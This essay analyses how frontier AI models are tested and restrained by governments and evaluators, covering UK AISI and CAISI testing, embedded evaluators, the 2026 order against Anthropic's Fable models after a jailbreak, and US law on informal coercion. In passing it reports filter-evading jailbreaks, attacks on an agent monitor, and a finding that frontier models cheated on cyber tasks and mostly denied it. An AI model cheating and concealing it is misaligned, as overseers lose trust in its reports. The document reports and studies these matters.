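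There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Yet an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing how long the government may keep a model or how it selects partners.

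A small developer that was not at the briefing has to decide whether to take part without having read the terms. Semafor had foreseen this problem in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors, so being chosen is worth money. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the partners or even which companies were invited.

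Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, what is being kept secret may not be very surprising. But the secrecy still prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats developers alike.

### What UK AISI has obtained

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, but its larger budget helps it make its tests useful to them. The clearest evidence that such tests change products comes from two accounts that developers published in September 2025. In one, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had changed its software and retrained its filters in response. It also credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI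 fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic described similar work with both bodies on the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. The testers found a way to get harmful requests past the filters by disguising them, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to block the whole class of attack.

These are real improvements, but the companies chose which cases to publish, and there is no matching list of findings they ignored. The repairs also disrupted the companies little compared with a delayed launch. A developer that fixes a filter in a day may respond differently to a finding that would take three months to fix.

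Developers have not always given UK AISI access on time. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test their models before release, although they had backed such tests at a safety summit with the prime minister five months earlier. Meta's head of global affairs objected to separate tests in every country and said his company's main relationship was with the American institute. In August 2025 Time magazine reported that Google had given UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it that March. UK AISI could complain in such cases but could not impose a penalty.

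The UK's testing body still publishes results that developers would probably prefer to keep quiet. In July 2026 it reported that five frontier models had all cheated on cyber tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Developers who cut off access after such a report would draw more attention to it, which gives a testing body with a public reputation some protection.

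### The request to let Americans test first

In September 2026 US officials asked for American testers to see new models before UK AISI does. The two countries had worked much more closely before. Their institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, and under that year's agreements the American institute was to consult its British partner on its feedback to developers.

The American order already puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners", and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could become one. US officials may have reasonable grounds for going first, because the models come from American companies and American infrastructure is easier to protect if fewer people know its weaknesses.

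How much Britain loses depends on when each team tests the model. If a developer makes a model available for four weeks before launch and the Americans test it alone for the first two, UK AISI has two weeks instead of the four it would have had if both teams had started together. It may run only its quickest tests, and its findings may come too late for the developer to act on. The developer also loses the benefit of two teams looking for different flaws at the same time.

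UK AISI can offer little to offset this pressure. The US government buys AI, controls chip exports and can investigate developers. A developer that must disappoint one of the two governments has good reason to disappoint the British one, even if it thinks UK AISI's tests are better. British access therefore depends partly on American consent, which will also affect other allies that rely on UK AISI's findings.

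### Testing under the eye of the White House

CAISI's position has weakened since the spring of 2026. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to the company. CNA relayed a report that, at about the time Burns left, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, held the post for a few months.

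In June, a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. By August, members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped.

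The informal reporting line to the White House, which the AP revealed in November, could get a warning about a dangerous model quickly to people who can act on it. It could also make several agencies less likely to test the same model separately. A White House official had earlier given coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for moving senior staff.

It also creates problems for trust. Developers give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards and tell it about unrepaired weaknesses. Anthropic, which has been in open conflict with parts of the administration, might reasonably fear that officials would use a bad result against it. A company in favour with the president might expect officials to play down its bad results. Either belief could do harm even if the testers were honest, because developers would change what they shared and outsiders would give the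 findings less weight.

A suppressed finding is harder to correct because CAISI's reporting line to the White House is informal. If the law placed CAISI in the White House, Congress would know whom to question. Now the Commerce Department and the White House can each say the other is responsible. Bills to give the centre a permanent legal basis have not passed.

The ban on publishing probably matters more than who the tester reports to. If a tester answers to politicians but publishes its methods and results, others have a chance to notice when something is wrong. The AP compares CAISSI with the federal car-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test data. Another laboratory could repeat those crash tests because anyone can buy the car, but outsiders can't repeat a secret test of an unreleased AI model.

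OpenAI called in June for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. It may value CAISI's expertise, and may also prefer a familiar civilian body to an intelligence agency.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Besides testing a finished model, such "embedded" evaluators can watch training, read internal records and ask engineers why they ignored a warning.

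In an earlier, smaller case of this practice, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in February and March 2026 to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR could also publish criticism. In its *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that a section of an Anthropic report on AI-driven research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a weak staff survey.

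Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as its embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, and Accenture does not meet that standard.

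The agreement with METR, announced in October, is stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to what Anthropic's risk team has, except for user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can ask them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. The Arabic-language news site El Badil reports that the METR employees can tell readers when they have removed something. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval.

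OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
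| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but might not know whether it was serious.

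Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff, and do not have the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the Accord, which calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, a much less demanding standard than employee-level access.

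Staff also need to feel safe when they talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who hear about the dismissals may tell evaluators less, and the evaluators would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

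Small teams can still find important problems. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities, though they examined only that one system. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas an AI company can narrow an evaluator's access or decline to renew the arrangement.

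METR refuses payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, although METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It still needs their permission to do the work. The evaluators inside a company can learn more about its conduct than a government tester who receives only the model, but they lack the government's classified knowledge of foreign attackers. Neither group has to tell the other what it finds.

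OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

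## What happens when a government wants a model held back?

Officials may conclude from early testing that a model is dangerous, but the American testing agreements give them no power to stop its release. In June 2026 the Trump administration got two developers to hold back their best models anyway. The Commerce Department issued a legal order to Anthropic, and two weeks later the White House made a request to OpenAI.

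### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked help with hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but both this account and Axios' come from Anthropic's side.

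Researchers at Amazon, a cloud provider and one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the filters. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials about the model that evening and the next morning.

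The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, describes three calls in which Amodei argued that officials had misunderstood the jailbreak. In all these accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything, and Anthropic did not agree to one.

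The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

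The order was a poor fit for the danger officials described. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. The order's main new effect was to cut off allies and foreign residents of the United States. Julia Black calls this instrument failure. The Commerce Department had no general power to recall a dangerous model, but it could impose export controls within hours.

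Even that power was uncertain. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, the kind of notice BIS can use to require a licence for particular chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such services, but says no earlier order had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export.

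### How good was the evidence?

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed the findings and seen enough evidence of a serious weakness. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

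Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a statutory process with clear rules.

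Anthropic later repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she is not a fully independent judge. But anyone else with the report could repeat the tests on the older models, whereas the NSA has not published its reasoning.

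The public evidence better supports Anthropic's view of this jailbreak, but officials could reasonably have worried about the next one. By Anthropic's account, the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but officials had only about a day to assess the reported jailbreak. Anthropic described the underlying model as better at hacking than almost any human expert, and had said someone would probably find a way to unlock many of its dangerous skills at once. Worry about another jailbreak would justify closer testing and perhaps a pause. A 90-minute deadline seems harder to justify on those grounds, because Anthropic could not have built and tested a better filter in that time.

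### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

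The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad. Under the terms in Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

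Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. The company promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and let them test the repairs;
- set aside computing power for government testing and research;
- share its reports on attackers before publishing them.

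Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. The company says that CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the order looks even weaker. But the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing assessments.

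The government therefore got better access and faster warnings, some of which it had been seeking through agreements with developers. Neither Lutnick's letter, as reported, nor Anthropic's list includes a penalty for breaking these promises, but Anthropic now knows that the department can send another letter.

### The request to OpenAI

At the start of June, OpenAI opposed giving the government a veto over model releases. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would instead ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. Three weeks later, OpenAI agreed to something close to a temporary veto.

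The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is called Sol. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The news site The Information broke the story on 25 June, citing a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

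OpenAI began the limited release the next day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder words than the memo, describing a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean OpenAI only informed officials, whereas waiting for their approval would have let them exclude customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, which supports the memo's version. OpenAI did not name the partners, but The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 had access through Amazon's cloud service.

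OpenAI explained publicly that it believed a short restriction was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also hoped to develop a repeatable process with the administration for later models. But it opposed making this kind of government control the long-term default, because it would keep the best tools from businesses, security staff and partners abroad. In a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman said of the arrangement that he thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but did not like the government "picking the customers".

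CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both statements can be literally true, since Anthropic was under a legal order and OpenAI was not, but that difference may not reassure a developer deciding when to release a model.

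OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but Fortune (2026) notes that he did not describe them. They may have included important repairs to the safeguards or affected only who got access and when, so outsiders cannot tell how much the delay improved safety.

### The two episodes compared

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
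|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Users lost access within five hours of the letter; Fable returned after 19 days | The limit applied from launch and lasted 13 days |
| **Scope** | Foreign nationals in law, all users in practice; Mythos 5 partly restored after two weeks | Everyone except a small group of partners |
| **Transparency** | A formal letter, which the press obtained; Anthropic described it the same day | No published request; known from a reported memo and OpenAI's post |
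| **Evidence shown** | Verbal evidence to Anthropic; none to the public | None to the public |
| **Cost** | Customers lost a product they were already using, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost access | Customers waited for a product they had not yet had |
| **Route of appeal** | Apply for a licence or go to court | None, apart from refusing or negotiating |

Timing explains much of the difference in disruption. A business that had built Fable into its software on 10 June had to replace it overnight, while a business waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using the previous version. Officials who want a delay therefore have good reason to ask before the launch, which requires early access to the model.

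The order also damaged a programme Trump had created in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI systems to allied countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the government was encouraging allies to depend on American models but had just cut them off from one without warning. The request to OpenAI did less harm of this kind, although it also kept foreign partners waiting.

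Neither company had a good way to contest the decision. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the letter did not specify what danger the company had to remove. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have found the decision even harder to contest, because OpenAI could tell it that the government had asked for the limit, while the White House could tell it that the decision was OpenAI's.

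The Anthropic case also shows the problem with an enforcement pyramid that has few steps. Officials went from persuasion to a worldwide licence requirement in one day. They could have given Anthropic a week to improve the filter, or asked it to serve only known organisations in the meantime. They accepted an arrangement like the second on 26 June, after everyone had gone without the models for two weeks.

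### Why did OpenAI agree?

The order to Anthropic is the obvious explanation. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that both OpenAI and the administration considered the new model "on par" with Mythos. After the order, an official had told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Lutnick, who had signed the order, called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval from government agencies.

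Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model shows why even a modest threat might have been enough to get OpenAI to delay. Suppose each day of delay before launch costs OpenAI $10 million in lost sales, and each day of a ban after launch costs $30 million because customers have to rebuild their systems. (Both figures are invented.) A 13-day delay would cost $130 million and a 19-day ban $570 million. OpenAI would then do better to accept the delay if it thought the chance of a ban was above about 23%. It did not know how long either would last, but it had just seen a rival face a ban after launch.

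Some evidence suggests that the order does not explain everything. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. This shows that OpenAI was willing to give officials an early look, but not that it would have let them approve its customers.

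The explanation closest to OpenAI's own is that it cooperated because it hoped for a lasting framework. The executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary process, but officials had not yet worked out the details. By cooperating, OpenAI could help write them and show Congress that compulsory approval was unnecessary. This motive fits its lobbying earlier in the month. It is also hard to separate from fear of an order, because a company that has just seen one has more reason to want predictable rules.

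The planned share offering probably mattered less. OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, and a fight with the government would have worried investors, so the offering may have made it more cautious. But Anthropic had also filed and still refused to withdraw Fable, so the offering does not explain why the two companies behaved differently. The New York Times also reported on 25 June that OpenAI was considering delaying the offering until 2027, which would have given it more time to recover from a dispute.

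OpenAI may also have worried about the model itself. It wrote that Sol did not cross the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework, but that tests could not capture every way people might use the model. It gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Such a concern would explain why OpenAI might start with a few trusted users, but not why the government should approve them, which is the part Altman disliked. OpenAI also told staff that this was not the arrangement it preferred for the long term.

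The public evidence best fits the explanation that OpenAI acted mainly because of the threat and secondarily in the hope of better rules, but internal records could overturn this judgement. The most useful would be OpenAI's launch plan from before 12 June. If it already provided for a small preview, the order probably changed little. If it set a general release for late June, something changed OpenAI's mind in the following two weeks. Notes of the calls with Lutnick would show whether he mentioned export controls, and advice from the banks handling the share offering would show whether investors were a factor in the decision. Comparing the list of partners OpenAI first proposed with the list the government approved would show how much control OpenAI gave up.

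If OpenAI later accepts similar limits when officials have no credible way to ban a model, its own concern or its interest in stable rules must explain more of its cooperation.

### What the episodes mean for later models

The June bargains also apply to later models. Lutnick's terms cover Anthropic's "future models", and the company has promised to let government testers see its most capable ones before broad release. Officials who see a model that early can ask for a delay before the launch date is public, and the developer can then move the date without telling anyone why.

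Governments probably ask developers to hold models back more often than the public record shows. Outsiders learned of the GPT-5.6 request because of a memo to staff, and OpenAI confirmed it only when it launched the preview. If OpenAI had kept the model private for two more weeks and then released it to everyone, the intervention might have looked like an ordinary delay.

Quiet refusals are just as hard to count. Anthropic's refusal on 12 June became public because the government responded with an order. If another developer refused a request and officials let the matter drop, neither side would have much reason to announce it. The Anthropic case may make refusing look more dangerous than it usually is, but other developers are still likely to judge the risk by the case they can see. One person familiar with the order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called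 it a "de-facto licensing regime".

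## When does informal pressure become improper coercion?

When officials persuade a company to do something they have no power to order, they can get the effect of a law without one being passed. Americans call this "jawboning". Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, gives the early example of President Kennedy, whom critics accused of it when he used the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to stop steel companies from raising prices. Scholars disagree about whether threats are ever a proper way to regulate. American courts have mostly considered the narrower question of whether the pressure punishes or suppresses speech, and few requests about AI safety do that.

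### The case against threats and the case for them

Lars Noah, an American law professor, made the best-known case against such pressure in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He argues that statutes give agencies wide discretion over things companies need, such as licences and product approvals. An agency can therefore threaten to withhold one unless the company agrees to something the statute does not let the agency demand. The company usually gives in because it will need the agency again. If it sues, the court may refuse to hear the case, because federal law generally allows courts to review only an agency's "final" action, and a threat is not final. As a result, the limits Congress placed on the agency have little practical effect.

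The Food and Drug Administration's warning letters illustrate the problem. According to work by Noah cited in Brito's *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (2014), the agency has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company until it fixed an alleged violation. When a company challenged a letter in court, the agency argued that it was too early to sue. This barrier is common in American law. *Bypassing agency adjudication* (2026), a study of agencies' own trial-like proceedings, counts at least 60 cases between August 2015 and July 2025 in which a court refused, wholly or partly, to review an action because it was not final.

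Noah's argument is weakest where the legislature has never considered the power in question. If Congress has debated a power and refused to grant it, an agency that uses threats to get the same result is defying Congress. That objection does not apply where Congress has made no decision, and Congress has made very few decisions about frontier AI.

Columbia law professor Tim Wu defended regulators' use of threats in *Agency Threats* (2011), at least for industries that are changing fast. Officials know little about such an industry, and formal rules are slow to make and slow to undo, so an early rule may lock a bad guess into law. If officials do nothing, companies settle their business practices without public input. Wu thinks a warning avoids both problems because officials can issue it quickly and withdraw it if they were wrong. He accepts that threats are much harder to justify in settled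 industries, and he considers them presumptively abusive when officials use them to get around an explicit limit set by Congress.

One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", such as the customer's freedom to use any application, though no rule required them to. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month, the company agreed to stop and paid $15,000. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had no jurisdiction to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a much larger company. As Brito points out, the case that Wu presents as a model therefore seems to be one of the uses of informal pressure that Wu himself calls abusive.

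Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, also thinks that Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing, because officials can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency procedures to make a rule quickly. His stronger objection is that Wu needs a threat to be strong enough to change what companies do, yet do little harm if it turns out to be mistaken. Officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a good threat. If they wrongly believe that a model is dangerous, a two-week delay does the developer the same harm whether they ordered it or only hinted at it.

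Brito's example is less one-sided than he suggests. Buckyballs were a desk toy made of small, strong magnets, and he describes how threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove their maker out of business. The company had put five warnings on its packaging and instructions, but children had been swallowing such magnets and suffering blocked intestines. If the agency had waited for a full rule, the toys would have stayed on sale.

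Wu could reply that a mistaken warning is easier to reverse than a mistaken statute. That is true if somebody checks whether the warning is still needed, so his argument supports temporary pressure while officials learn. Frontier AI changes as fast as any industry he had in mind, but his argument is now stronger for new dangers, such as groups of AI agents that break into other companies' systems, than for safety frameworks and basic incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on those.

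### How American courts draw the line

The constitutional rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent literature. The commission could not ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and told them that the police had the lists too. A paperback distributor stopped selling the listed books, and police officers visited to see what he had done with them. The Supreme Court held that this "system of informal censorship" violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

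*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now also houses the state's AI office. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and it ruled unanimously that the case could go ahead. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress its speech.

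To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the whole exchange, and in particular at:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences of refusing.

Whether informal pressure is coercive depends on several factors, including the official's tone and power over the company, and none is decisive alone. A polite letter from an official who is investigating the company may be coercive, while an angry speech by a senator with no power over it may not be.

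Before *Vullo*, lower courts disagreed about whether to ask if the official meant to suppress speech or if the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the company's will. Lakier argues that *Vullo* settled this disagreement in favour of a stricter rule, under which officials may never intentionally use threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, even if the threat is small or fails. She acknowledges that the Court did not expressly reject the looser approach, so some judges may continue to use it.

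Even a clear rule against coercion is of little use to people who lack standing, the right to bring a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. The plaintiffs needed to link a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's treatment of their own posts, and show that this was likely to happen again. They could not, partly because the platforms had their own moderation policies and might have removed the posts anyway.

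The evidence is also hard to find. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) sorts the 92 events from 2021 that the trial court in that case described. Sixty-seven were emails, calls or meetings, which outsiders learned about only because the lawsuit forced the two sides to disclose them.

A user who loses access to an AI model after officials call its developer would also struggle to show that the call caused the restriction, because the developer has its own safety policy and can say that it would have imposed the restriction anyway. The developer could prove that it received a threat, but it has the most to lose by suing. The NRA had an easier case to plead than the social media users because it could name the official, the insurer and the bargain she allegedly offered.

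### Does a safety request restrict speech?

Most of what officials ask of AI companies has little to do with speech. A developer asked to secure its model weights, report a break-in or allow testing before release is still free to say what it likes. It may worry about its trade secrets or doubt that the agency has any right to ask, but neither is a free-speech objection.

It is less clear whether the First Amendment limits requests to delay a release. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the comparison with source code is imperfect. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's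 death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer that wants to publish its weights for anyone to download probably has a better First Amendment argument than one that sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers.

Some requests plainly concern speech, such as a request that a developer change what its model says about the president or leave an embarrassing test result out of a report. If officials penalised a developer for criticising them in public, it could have a First Amendment claim even if the penalty only affected its contracts.

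The *Vullo* rule therefore offers a company little help against most safety requests. It stops officials from doing informally what the Constitution forbids them to do by law, but Congress could probably require testing before release without violating the Constitution. An official who obtains such tests by threats may be bypassing Congress, which is Noah's complaint. The company then has to argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers or ignored a required procedure, and a court may refuse to review the case because the agency has taken no final action.

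### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main AI case about coercion began with a customer, the Pentagon, that wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. No law required Anthropic to insist on the limits it sought, so they were voluntary safety measures of the kind that other officials try to obtain.

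The talks failed in late February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose business with other companies as well as its own contract.

Because the two statutes send challenges to different courts, Anthropic sued twice, with opposite results.

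| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Title 10, section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Is a hostile motive necessary?** | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
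| **Result** | Designation unlawful and permanently blocked | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The California judge had already issued a temporary injunction, writing that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. In the final ruling, the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

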